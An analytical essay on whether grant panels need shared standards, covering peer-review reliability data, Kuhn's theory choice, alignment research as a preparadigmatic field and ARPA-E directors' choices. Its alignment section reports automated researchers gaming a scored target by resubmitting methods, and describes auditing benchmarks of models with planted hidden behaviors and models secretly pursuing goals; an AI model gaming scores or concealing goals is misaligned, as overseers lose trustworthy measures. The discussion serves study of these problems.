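If shared standards made reviewers agree, physicists should agree about physics proposals much more than reviewers in more divided fields agree about theirs. Some of the best-known evidence on this comes from a 1981 study of the National Science Foundation (NSF) by Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon. According to Stevan Harnad, a critic of the study, the researchers took 25 funded and 25 unfunded NSF proposals in each of three fields (chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics) and sent all 150 to new reviewers, following NSF's procedure for reviews by mail.

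*A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (Lee, 2012) reports that when Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers rate proposals, the new average ratings would have reversed the funding decision for about a quarter of them. Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that an applicant's success depends largely on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

A reversal rate of a quarter is less bad than it sounds. Half of the proposals had won funding, so coin tosses would have reversed about half of the decisions. The result is therefore midway between a perfectly repeatable process and pure chance. If ratings follow a bell curve, we would expect this result when the average ratings of two groups of reviewers correlate at about 0.7. The figure is rough, since Harnad complains that the published report is incomplete on crucial points and that he had to guess at some of them.

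For premise 4 the differences between fields matter more than the overall figure. Lee collected estimates of the reliability of a single reviewer.

| Funder and field | Reliability of one reviewer |
|---|---|
| NSF, chemical dynamics | 0.25 |
| NSF, solid-state physics | 0.32 |
| NSF, economics | 0.37 |
| Australian Research Council, physical sciences | 0.19 |
| Australian Research Council, social sciences and humanities | 0.21 |

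Economists agreed with one another at least as well as physicists and chemists did, and Australian reviewers in the social sciences and humanities did no worse than those in the physical sciences. Agreement also doesn't improve when reviewers score one criterion at a time. At the Australian Research Council, the reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.17 for originality and 0.15 for methodology, although one might expect researchers to share firmer standards for methodology.

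This makes it less surprising that the Norwegian funders' outside experts disagreed more than general panel members did. Reviewers who know a subject well, or who belong to a field with settled foundations, don't seem to agree about new work more than other reviewers do.

The comparison between fields has three weaknesses. Reliability depends on how much the proposals differ in quality, which may vary by field. Economics is a doubtful stand-in for a field without a paradigm, since Kuhn suspected that economists agree about their subject more than other social scientists do about theirs. In the Australian competition, applicants could nominate some of their own reviewers, who gave higher scores than those the panel chose. If some nominated reviewers came from the applicant's own school of thought, the figures may understate the disagreement between schools.

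Stephen Cole's *The Hierarchy of the sciences?* (1983) also compared the natural and social sciences more broadly, drawing together seven years of his own studies. He found no significant differences on several measures, according to *Hard and soft science*, an encyclopedia article. Cole distinguished a field's core, which nearly everyone in it accepts, from its research frontier, where natural scientists disagree much as social scientists do. Grant proposals are nearly always about the frontier, so the fact that all physicists accept Newton's laws for everyday objects does little to help a physics panel judge them.

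Later studies did find differences between fields. In *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli and Glänzel (2013) found support for the traditional ranking in publication data, and noted that earlier tests usually compared only a few fields and contradicted one another. McFarland and co-authors measured consensus and the speed of discovery from the text of articles in eight disciplines, and found consistent differences between the hard sciences and the social sciences. But both studies used published work. Physicists may share more standards than sociologists when they write up results, and still agree no better than sociologists about which experiment to fund next.

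This evidence suggests that shared standards are not enough to make reviewers agree on proposals. It doesn't show that a panel can do without them, since the NSF's physicists presumably agreed on what a successful experiment would look like. A supporter of premise 4 can therefore accept all the numbers above. But low agreement among alignment reviewers doesn't prove that the field lacks standards, because solid-state physicists don't agree very well either.

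### Shared values applied differently

Kuhn offered a reason why people with the same standards disagree. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) he lists five features of a good scientific theory:

- accuracy
- consistency, both internal and with other accepted theories
- scope, meaning that it explains more than it was designed to explain
- simplicity
- fruitfulness in leading to new findings

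Scientists accept all five, he argues, but each is imprecise and they often conflict.

His main illustration is the choice between Ptolemy's earth-centered astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centered astronomy. Accuracy didn't settle it, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Consistency favored Ptolemy, since the accepted explanation of why stones fall required the earth to stand still. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, while Ptolemy needed two.

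Reviewers who all value impact, feasibility and novelty face the same problem, and it can be hard even for one reviewer. Suppose she ranks three proposals in this way:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | A | B | C |
| Feasibility | B | C | A |
| Novelty | C | A | B |

Suppose reviewers rank three papers, A, B and C, on three criteria. If A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, counting criteria gives no winner. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses the philosopher Samir Okasha's more general version of this problem. He applied a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow to Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, and concluded that no rule meeting certain reasonable conditions can combine the separate rankings into one overall ranking.

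Funders avoid this difficulty by asking for scores instead of rankings, but then somebody has to decide how many points of feasibility a point of novelty is worth. A panel could agree on every criterion and still not agree on how to combine them. Lee (2015), in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, argues that combining them can itself be a source of bias when reviewers systematically put some criteria above others.

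Kuhn thinks it is useful that scientists apply the same values differently, because some then take a chance on a new theory while others don't. This may be how a community spreads its risk. In the postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he points out that most proposals for new theories prove to be wrong, so science would stop if everyone embraced each one, but there would be few or no revolutions if nobody ever took a chance on them.

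Kuhn's argument is a good defense of disagreement among scientists, but not of panels. Suppose seven experts out of ten prefer one approach and three prefer another. If each controls a tenth of the budget, the less popular approach gets 30% of the money. If the ten form a panel that averages its members' scores, that approach may get nothing. If the funder makes one of the ten its only program manager, the approach has a 30% chance of getting everything. The funder reliably gets the benefit Kuhn describes only when several people control separate budgets.

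Lee uses Kuhn's argument against researchers who treat low agreement between reviewers as proof that peer review doesn't work. Many of them assume that each proposal has a single true quality, which reviewers measure with some error. Judged this way, a grant reviewer has a reliability of about 0.2, similar to that of a Rorschach inkblot test. Lee objects that two reviewers may both value novelty and still reasonably disagree about whether a project is novel, because they start with different ideas of which features matter.

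Lee cites an analysis of more than 400 reviews of 153 manuscripts submitted to psychology journals. Two reviewers of the same manuscript mostly commented on different aspects of it, so they rarely agreed or disagreed about the same point. This fits her explanation, but it would also fit careless reviewers who each noticed only some of the flaws. Lee finds disagreement between reviewers easiest to defend as reasonable when rival theories each have successes and failures and no available evidence can show which of these matter most. She leaves open whether it is reasonable in a settled field, and she grants that even reasonable disagreement can make an applicant's success depend on which reviewers are chosen.

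The philosopher John Norton raises a more basic objection in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, where he criticizes calling the criteria for theories "values" at all. If two people disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, whereas two people can legitimately hold opposite values. Grant reviewers disagree in both ways. Reviewers of the wireless nerve implant may reasonably differ about how much a funder should pay for novelty. But whether the implant will receive enough power is a question of fact, so if one reviewer is certain that it will and another is certain that it won't, one of them is wrong. Kuhn's argument gives no reason to tolerate such mistakes, although a funder may not find out who made them until the work is done.

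### Panels that cross disciplines

Some funders ask one panel to choose between proposals from fields with different standards. The sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of such panels for *How Professors Think* (2009). According to Lee's summary, she found that disciplines attach different meanings to criteria such as originality and significance. Lee adds examples from research on what gets published. The interest in novelty appears in medicine as a preference for trials in which a new treatment beats the standard one, and in the social and behavioral sciences as a preference for new effects over attempts to repeat old experiments.

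These panels still make decisions, so a common understanding of the criteria can't be strictly necessary. Members can instead defer to one another, judging each proposal by the criteria of its own field and trusting the member who knows that field. If the electricians of 1740 had done this, the other two would have accepted each specialist's 9, and all three bold proposals would have beaten the catalogue's 6.

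The panel still couldn't rank the three 9s, so the funder would need a rule for dividing the money. NIH's percentiles are such a rule. They rank applications only within a study section, so NIH can treat the 10th percentile in neurology like the 10th percentile in immunology without anyone comparing the proposals.

Deference also gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate. A reviewer whose scores go unchallenged can give a 9 to everything from his own school of thought. Lee, citing the philosopher David Hull, notes that reviewers sometimes judge an ally's work too weak to publish, but a funder that defers to reviewers depends on them to show this restraint.

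The more serious difficulty is that deferring to experts works less well between rival schools than between separate disciplines. According to Kuhn, different scientific communities very rarely investigate the same problems, so a historian loses little by trusting an economist about economics. But rival schools approach the same subject from incompatible viewpoints and question one another's foundations. In early electrical research, a theorist who focused on attraction wouldn't defer about the Leyden jar to one who treated electricity as a fluid, because he considered himself an expert on electricity too.

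Multidisciplinary panels show that peer review can work without common standards when each field has its own and the other reviewers accept its authority. Alignment research probably includes some cases that meet this condition and some that don't. A computer scientist could defer to an economist about Bergemann and Morris's proposal, much as panelists from different university departments might defer to each other. Deference would be harder for two researchers who disagree about whether experiments on today's AI systems can teach us anything about much more capable ones.

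### Ranking proposals and recognizing success

Premise 4 combines two needs. A funder needs standards for ranking proposals in advance and, to learn from its choices, standards for recognizing afterwards whether the work succeeded. A field may have one and not the other. When ARPA-E paid for new batteries, experts could disagree about which design was the most promising, but anyone could later check whether a battery cost $250 per kilowatt-hour. By contrast, members of a single school of thought may agree on which proposals are best and be pleased with the results, while the rest of the field sees no progress.

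Premise 4 is too strong as a claim about ranking. Physics panels seem to manage with poor agreement, and even a divided panel can weed out bad proposals, because reviewers generally agree more about those than about good ones. One reason, Lee suggests, is that some proposals may not be significant, sound or novel in any respect, so it doesn't matter which features a reviewer looks at.

Weeding out bad work also requires much less agreement than a paradigm provides. Kuhn recounts that chemists in the early nineteenth century agreed on the laws governing the proportions in which substances combine but disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. A chemist who didn't believe in atoms could still have judged whether one who did had weighed substances carefully.

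The premise holds only for choices between rival schools. A panel that averages its members' scores makes these choices poorly because it tends to favor proposals that offend nobody. Deference or a fixed share of the budget for each school would reduce this problem, and so would a program manager, who applies one set of standards and can't be deadlocked. But the manager's standards also come from some school, or from one person's mixture of several, and the funder can't choose a manager any more neutrally than it can choose a panel.

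The claim that funders need to recognize success is better founded. Premise 7 of the case against program managers depends on it, but a funder that can't recognize success also can't tell whether a panel or a lottery chose well. The problem therefore remains whether the funder keeps panels or abolishes them.

Recognizing success may not require a full paradigm, though. Researchers did not settle the foundations of electricity until about 1780, but a Leyden jar stored charge whatever its owner thought electricity was. A funder in 1745 could have seen that the jar worked, even if it could not have settled which theory was right. A school that mainly offered a better explanation of electrical attraction would have been much harder to judge.

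## How far alignment research lacks shared standards

Premise 3 of the case for program managers is that alignment research lacks shared standards. People in the field often call it preparadigmatic for this reason. The description fits some alignment research much better than the rest. Researchers who disagree about nearly everything can still agree that a new training method made a model lie less often on a test, but they may never agree on whether an essay about the nature of agency brought anyone closer to safe AI.

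### What follows from calling the field preparadigmatic

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of agency, argues that alignment researchers have no common set of "frames" (ways of looking at the problem). Each researcher therefore has to spend a lot of effort explaining their own frames, tools and strategy to the others. Wentworth thinks these discussions are a necessary step towards a paradigm.

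His working arrangements suited a field without shared standards. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* he reported that he set his own agenda, earned about $90,000 that year and published mostly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much alignment research appears. A grant application took him about a day to write, and he usually got a decision within about a month. If nobody shares an applicant's view of the problem, a panel would mostly be judging that view, so there is some appeal in deciding quickly based on the person.

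The LessWrong post *Review AI Alignment posts* reports that many researchers, including staff at Open Philanthropy, wished the field had more of a review process. Its author had hesitated to set up anything official, partly because shared standards of quality are hard to create in a preparadigmatic field.

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Marks argues that alignment research needs agreed measures of progress. He writes that people who design model architectures know what they are trying to improve and can measure whether they have improved it, while alignment researchers often can't tell whether their work is succeeding. Marks complains that, without such measures, a small group of thought leaders effectively guides the field. He proposes that researchers who build tools for finding hidden flaws in AI systems should compete on a standard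 set of tests.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed in a comment on Marks's post. He called "numbers-go-up science" an oxymoron because the best science produces new ways of describing the world, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones. He argued that asking the young Einstein to pick a metric for physics theories and improve it would not have led to relativity. He regards judging the quality of research as a scientist's core skill and is happy for junior researchers to disagree with one another and pursue the ideas they believe in.

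Ngo's position supports premise 5, that a capable individual can choose well without consensus, but it makes premise 6 harder to satisfy. If only a good scientist can recognize good alignment research, a funder who isn't a good scientist has to rely on reputation, and reputation comes from the same small group that Marks worries about.

### Results that rival schools would accept

Some people in the field think this use of Kuhn gets him wrong. Kuhn wrote that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving a few problems that practitioners already regard as acute. On this reading, researchers should find out which problems the rival schools all consider important and solve one with their own methods, because explaining their frames to others will not produce a paradigm. The other schools would have to take notice of such a solution, as electricians of every school took notice of the Leyden jar.

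This reply suggests a way for a funder to choose which problems to support. The funder could ask a researcher from each of the field's main schools to name problems whose solution would impress them, whoever solved it, and then fund attempts at the problems that several of them name. The researchers would not have to agree on the best approach. The procedure fails only if their lists don't overlap, and the funder could find that out cheaply.

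A second reply is that alignment resembles engineering more than physics. Physicists with rival theories may disagree about what an explanation is, whereas alignment researchers mostly agree on the goal, an advanced AI that is good for humanity, and disagree about how to build it. The Apollo program would then be a better comparison than the early study of light. Future theories of AI systems may also turn out more like biology than physics, with many messy mechanisms and few elegant laws. Most of the work would then come after researchers had agreed on the broad picture and could understand one another.

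Apollo is an imperfect comparison because NASA could test an engine on a stand and fly the spacecraft without a crew before it sent anyone to the moon. Alignment researchers can test today's models, but they disagree about how much those tests reveal about far more capable systems. At one extreme is the view that a method that works on current models will also work on their successors, which would make alignment an ordinary experimental subject. At the other is the view that success today is no evidence about systems smarter than their testers. Most researchers are probably somewhere in between, and where they stand affects which projects they would fund. Reviewers who agree on the goal can therefore still disagree about whether a project makes progress toward it.

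### Three ways of judging a result

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how people could check the alignment research that AI systems may soon produce in bulk. The same question applies to research by people. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how others evaluate it, and alignment research includes all three, so his account is more useful than a simple yes or no to premise 3.

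| Kind of work | Example in alignment | How people judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Making a model lie less often on a standard test | They read the score |
| Normal science | Finding out what a pattern of activity inside a model represents | They run further experiments and argue about what the results mean |
| Conceptual research | Proposing a strategy for controlling AI systems that nobody has built yet | They think about it and argue |

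Carlsmith says that "lots of" alignment research is normal science. Researchers train models, run experiments and compare results much as other machine-learning researchers do, and he thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating such work. He attributes this record to experiments that can show an idea to be wrong and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Fields that have less of either make slower progress. For instance, neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

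Conceptual research has neither check when someone has to judge it. Carlsmith's examples outside alignment are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements can last for centuries. His examples within alignment include descriptions of how an AI might cause a catastrophe, attempts to define agency, and overall strategies for building advanced AI safely.

Conceptual work can also become testable. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and others proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, so that the judge could supervise answers too difficult to check alone. The proposal was mostly conceptual because models at the time could hardly argue, but researchers can now test versions of it on real models. Premise 3 may therefore be true of an idea when a funder first sees it and false five years later.

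### Work with a measurable target

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give the clearest evidence against premise 3 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and tested whether these could fix ten familiar faults in small language models, including deception, flattering the user, and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Two of the three human researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, so the company was partly testing its own product.

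For each fault, three to five public tests supplied a score. The researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one a method closed:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

If a model resisted 40% of jailbreaks before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the tests, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 10% and 10% of the gaps on three tests would score 20%, although the ordinary average is 33%. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero. A method was also disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

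Five automated researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, training a model for about 30 minutes per attempt and reading one another's results. On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another test that the automated researchers had not seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and improved the models' behavior in nearly all comparisons in Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior.

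Chen and his co-authors also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and proposed 30 ideas covering seven faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic gives the example of deception, where the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

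Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted a single idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated its score.

This matters for premise 3 because nobody had to settle by argument which ideas were better. A skeptic of the whole approach and an enthusiast could read the same scores. This kind of work therefore has shared standards for recognizing success.

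Clear standards for finished work don't seem to have made success easy to predict. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, although experienced specialists wrote all of them. A grant panel reading those proposals would have chosen among ideas that mostly needed further work. Physics panels are in much the same position, since they have clear standards for finished experiments but are poor at predicting how unfinished ones will turn out.

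In two extra runs, the researchers let the automated system try a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. These methods did as well as or better than the others on the tests used for scoring. In Petri's simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery. Two runs are too few for a general conclusion, but they illustrate how a funder with a measurable target can try a strange idea and judge it by its score, without relying on a reviewer's opinion.

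A measurable target also encourages cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts they monitored. In 26 of these, the system resubmitted a method it had already tried, in case it scored higher by chance, which human researchers have also done.

The researchers limit their claim to failures that people can already measure. The paper's title mentions only "well-characterized" failures, though a version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The researchers say the results may not carry over to open-ended research whose quality is hard to check, and that even good scores on these tests are only a proxy for how a model will behave in use.

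### From a test score to a judgment about safety

Researchers find it harder to agree on whether a test measures the right thing, as Marks's own field, alignment auditing, shows. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared set of 56 language models, each with a hidden behavior that it does not disclose when asked, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty. Researchers can now compare auditing tools by how well they uncover these behaviors, much as Marks had proposed.

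A skeptic can accept every result on such a test and still doubt its value, because the researchers planted the behaviors deliberately. A flaw that arises by itself in training may take a different form inside the model, so a tool that found every planted behavior might still miss flaws that arose naturally. Repeating the test will not settle this disagreement about relevance.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why such disagreements are so common in alignment. They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts can verify success on a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, and reliably agree on it. On a fuzzy task, reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly.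 The worrying tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

Alignment has many questions with no shared standard for judging the answers, according to Bowkis and colleagues, because nobody can safely measure what alignment researchers care about. Researchers can time a model to see whether it is faster, but they can't find out whether a powerful AI would betray its users by putting it in a position to do serious harm and waiting. They have to test weaker models, run simulated scenarios and look for warning signs in the model's internal workings, then judge what the results imply.

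Combining the evidence is difficult even if each paper is correct. Suppose that before looking at any research, a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten papers then report results that are each twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 0.1%. But suppose the papers all rely on one theory of how models behave, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore give no evidence about the model. The chance of a hidden goal is then about 5%. Two reviewers could agree about all ten papers and still reach opposite conclusions about the model because they trust the theory to different degrees.

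Other sciences often correct such mistakes by trial and error. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light traveled through this medium, but experiments and Einstein's theory eventually forced the field to give up the idea. But a developer that wrongly concludes its model is safe may discover the mistake only after releasing it.

Bowkis and colleagues also list choosing between research directions, a large part of a grantmaker's job, among the tasks that are hard to supervise. If that is right, both panels and program managers are bad at it in ways they can't easily detect, so this difficulty by itself favors neither.

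### Conceptual work

Readers of conceptual research can often check only the argument itself. Carlsmith concedes that thinking provides some evidence, and that philosophy and ethics have made progress. But people in these subjects disagree more widely and for longer than experimental scientists do, so he is wary of relying on their judgment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, have argued for many years about how hard alignment is. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists, who fund much of this work, spent ten years trying to decide which of the two to believe. Yudkowsky considers both men honest, and their disagreement persisted even though each could explain his reasons at length to an interested audience.

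Researchers also disagree about how much conceptual work matters. Carlsmith reports that some people think it is the only kind that counts and others think it is basically irrelevant. Carlsmith himself expects that some conceptual advances will be necessary before anyone can safely build an AI far beyond human ability, but he is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy human-level AI researcher will mainly take experiments. Reviewers with these different views would disagree about the value of conceptual work before reading a proposal.

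Mathematical work is only a partial exception. Referees from any school of thought can check whether a proof about idealized agents is valid. But Carlsmith points out that much of the value of such work is supposed to lie in its definitions, which try to capture an informal idea such as agency or honesty in mathematical form. No proof can show that a definition captures the idea well, so a panel with excellent standards for checking the theorem may have none for judging its definitions.

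### Attempts to review it

Before making a grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to read several of MIRI's papers. MIRI was working on the mathematical foundations of reasoning and agency, some of the most abstract work in the field, and Open Philanthropy found it unusually difficult to evaluate. The reviewers were largely unimpressed. The funder concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It gave MIRI $500,000 for general support despite strong reservations.

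In 2017 the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One of the main reasons was a very positive review of a MIRI paper on "logical induction", a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher whom the foundation considered outstanding. Its advisers remained skeptical on balance, but the review made the foundation more confident that MIRI's work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, especially since it was so unlike other safety research.

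This reviewer was what grant panels call a champion. The one enthusiastic review would have made little difference if the foundation had averaged opinions, but staff weighed it against the others and used their discretion. The episode shows that outside reviewers can assess the technical quality of highly abstract alignment work and that a funder can use their assessments. The work's usefulness is still disputed, because no later result has settled the question for both the enthusiast and the skeptics.

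The Alignment Forum's experiment relied on volunteers. LessWrong holds an annual review in which users nominate, criticize and vote on older posts. *Review AI Alignment posts* encouraged researchers to treat the review of posts from 2021 as a trial run for a proper review process in alignment. By then, users had nominated 88 alignment posts, including a well-known report from Christiano's group on how to extract information that an AI system has but doesn't include in its answers.

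Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that he didn't expect much from it. He had often complained that alignment posts were confused or stated claims without arguing for them, but he doubted that reviewers would catch these faults. At first he said that reviewers would need to be better thinkers than the authors. When someone objected that reviewers only needed to make different mistakes from the authors, he agreed but did not change his prediction.

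Shah also expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether a piece of work was worth doing. Academic referees spend most of their effort on the details, he argued, because they can take for granted that the problem matters to their field. Reviews of the details would help him much more, since they help readers judge how strong the evidence is. He estimated that he had already spent about six months debating the deeper disagreements, and thought the main obstacle was finding a form of debate that would make progress.

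Shah said that alignment work often makes technical claims that nobody disputes, while people disagree significantly about whether it makes progress on alignment. To find work whose progress on alignment might be uncontroversial, he said, one would first have to pick a particular school of thought. He was replying to one of the site's regular contributors, who had suggested that a review could usefully publish such disagreements by attaching short dissents to each post. Shah thought that researchers didn't need a review to learn about them. A funder might, though, because a review would show which projects appeal only to one school and which impress people outside it.

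A more formal attempt began in 2026. *An Alignment Journal*, an announcement by the managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, describes a peer-reviewed journal that will focus at first on conceptual and theoretical work. They argue that machine-learning conferences are a poor venue for this work, partly because it rarely improves scores on standard benchmarks. The journal's advisory board includes Irving and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

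The editors plan three departures from ordinary refereeing:

- They will pay reviewers and publish their names, to get more of their attention.
- Reviewers will write a short guide to each accepted paper, explaining who should read it, what it contributes and what its weaknesses are.
- AI tools will flag checkable errors, help to find reviewers, and compare reviewers' comments with what the paper actually says.

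The editors said that submissions would open in April 2026 at the earliest, and that they eventually hoped to get from submission to publication in about a month. They promised to publish figures on the journal's speed, its reviewers' workload and its authors' satisfaction. Readers could use these figures to judge whether the process is efficient, but to measure whether reviewers agree, the editors would have to send some papers to two separate sets of reviewers.

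The journal's scope shows where its editors think standards are strongest. Reviewers will ask whether a paper is theoretically sound and deepens understanding, but won't try to predict its long-term effect on the world. When a reader asked whether the journal would accept speculative philosophy, one reply was that publishing in fields with less objective criteria is risky for a new technical journal, since even a slight impression of softness could hurt it. This is a sensible way to start a journal, but a funder can't copy it. A journal can publish two sound papers from rival schools and let readers decide which matters more, while a funder with money for one project has to choose between them.

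### Where premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is false for work aimed at a measurable fault. People of different schools can agree that a method reduced the fault on a test, and funders can set such tests before they award grants. The premise is partly true for the large body of experimental work that resembles the rest of machine learning. Reviewers can use ordinary scientific standards to judge whether an experiment was well designed, and they can expect later experiments to expose some mistakes. But they have no agreed way to decide how much they can infer about future models from a result on current ones.

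Alignment research mostly lacks shared standards for conceptual work and for judging whether an advanced system is safe overall. Even there, reviewers can identify an invalid proof or an argument that assumes its conclusion. They disagree mainly about relevance, and the outside reviews of MIRI suggest that a strong reviewer's opinion of technical quality may change a funder's mind without settling that disagreement.

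The UK's Alignment Project had to compare these projects in one competition. Experiments can test Silverstein and Ganguli's attempt to make the results of training more predictable. Other economists can check any theorems Bergemann and Morris prove about incentives. Experts can test whether LawZero's system reasons in a way people can follow. Any competent panel could monitor each project by its own standards, but choosing between them also requires an opinion about what will make future AI systems safe.

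The case for program managers is therefore strongest when a funder is choosing between schools of thought, and weak when it is choosing between two training methods for the same fault. But while a funder can judge a manager's record on measurable faults fairly well, it has little evidence for judging it when the manager's main contribution is to back one school over another.

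## What changes when one person decides

Premise 5 of the case for program managers is that a capable individual can choose well without consensus. Nobody has tested this properly by having a manager and a panel judge the same proposals, funding everything that either chose, and comparing the results. The closest substitute for such a test is the record of ARPA-E, the energy agency modelled on DARPA, which collects scores from outside reviewers and then lets a program director choose.

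### What ARPA-E's directors chose

Goldstein and Kearney obtained the scores of 1,216 full proposals submitted to ARPA-E between 2009 and 2015. The agency selected 31% of the proposals, which had three reviews each on average. Goldstein and Kearney left out the agency's open competitions, where several directors shared the decisions.

They then worked out which proposals would have won on scores alone. They ranked all the proposals in a program by average score and, if the director had funded ten, drew a line under the tenth. A funded proposal below the line got its grant because of the director's choice. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, which cost $393 million, 55% were below the line. The share was 52% when they ranked by lowest score and 47% when they ranked by highest score.

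Directors paid the scores some attention, but not much. They took a smaller share of their projects from below the line than the roughly 69% expected if they had ignored the scores completely. An extra point of average score, on the 5-point scale, raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, whereas strict ranking would have raised it by 47.

The 55% is a poor measure of the directors' boldness, because a second group of reviewers would also have disagreed with the first. The spread of ARPA-E's scores implies a reliability of roughly 0.45 for the average of three reviewers, close to that of the Norwegian funders. If scores follow a bell curve, three new reviewers choosing the top 31% would have taken about half of their winners from below the first group's cutoff. This rough calculation suggests that directors departed from the scores about as often as another panel would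 have.

Between proposals with the same average score, directors tended to pick the one on which reviewers disagreed more. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 5, 3.5 and 2 was about 21 percentage points more likely to be selected than one with three scores of 3.5. A high top score improved a proposal's chances, and a low bottom score made almost no difference after accounting for the top score.

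The preference for champions is fairly modest, though. Directors mostly agreed with the middle reviewer. After Goldstein and Kearney controlled for the median score, each extra point from the most enthusiastic reviewer added only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 3.1). When they dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, that effect became larger and clearer, but the effect of disagreement in general was no longer statistically significant.

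They also searched the 3,561 written reviews for 15 adjectives related to risk. Only "creative" predicted selection after accounting for the average score. A proposal's chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher if one of its three reviewers used the word. But the word appeared in only about 70 reviews (2%), and with 15 words tested, there is perhaps a one in ten chance that at least one would look this strong by luck.

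The word "novel" matters more for the argument about peer review. Reviewers used it in 21% of reviews and gave those proposals about the same scores as the rest, and directors were no more likely to fund them. So ARPA-E's directors favored contested proposals, and perhaps creative ones, but there is no sign that they favored novelty as such or that the agency's reviewers penalized it, although a word in a review is a poor measure of how novel a plan is.

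Nine current and former staff told Goldstein and Kearney how they chose. Several directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments. Some discounted reviewers who were far from their own field or known to be harsh. They also wanted several technical approaches in each program, so that at least one might reach the target. The battery program, for example, backed new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs without lithium. A reviewer who has seen only a few proposals can't judge how well one complements the others. This is an advantage of having one person see everything, but a panel that met to discuss its whole list would have it too.

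### How the projects turned out

Goldstein and Kearney recorded whether each finished project had produced a publication, a patent application, or market engagement, such as private investment, a new company or a product. The table compares projects below the line with those above it, adjusting for the program, the size of the award and the type of organization. The ranges are plus or minus two standard errors.

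| Result by the end of the study | Share of all 165 projects | Difference for projects below the line (percentage points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −21 to +10 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −21 to +26 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |

Goldstein and Kearney conclude that the low-scoring projects performed equally well, but the ranges are wide, so "no detectable difference" would be more accurate. The true gap in patent applications could be 20 points in either direction, on a base of 42%. In two other comparisons, projects that ranked low on their worst review were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application (standard error 6.6) and 11 points less likely to have any of the three results. With 15 comparisons, one or two such gaps could be chance,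 but they are a reason not to assume that a hostile reviewer is always wrong.

Even if the two groups did perform equally, that would not show that the directors had chosen well. Projects below the line would do as well as those above it if the directors were excellent at spotting hidden merit, but also if neither reviewers nor directors could tell which projects would succeed. Separating the two explanations would require outcomes for the proposals that scored well but that directors turned down, and ARPA-E has none.

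The time span is also short. The last of the 165 projects began in June 2014, and the count stopped at the end of 2015, or early 2016 for market engagement. New energy technology takes decades to spread, and the case for backing contested ideas is that a few will eventually succeed well enough to make up for the rest. The count also excludes projects still running at the end of 2015, possibly including some that the agency had extended because they were going well.

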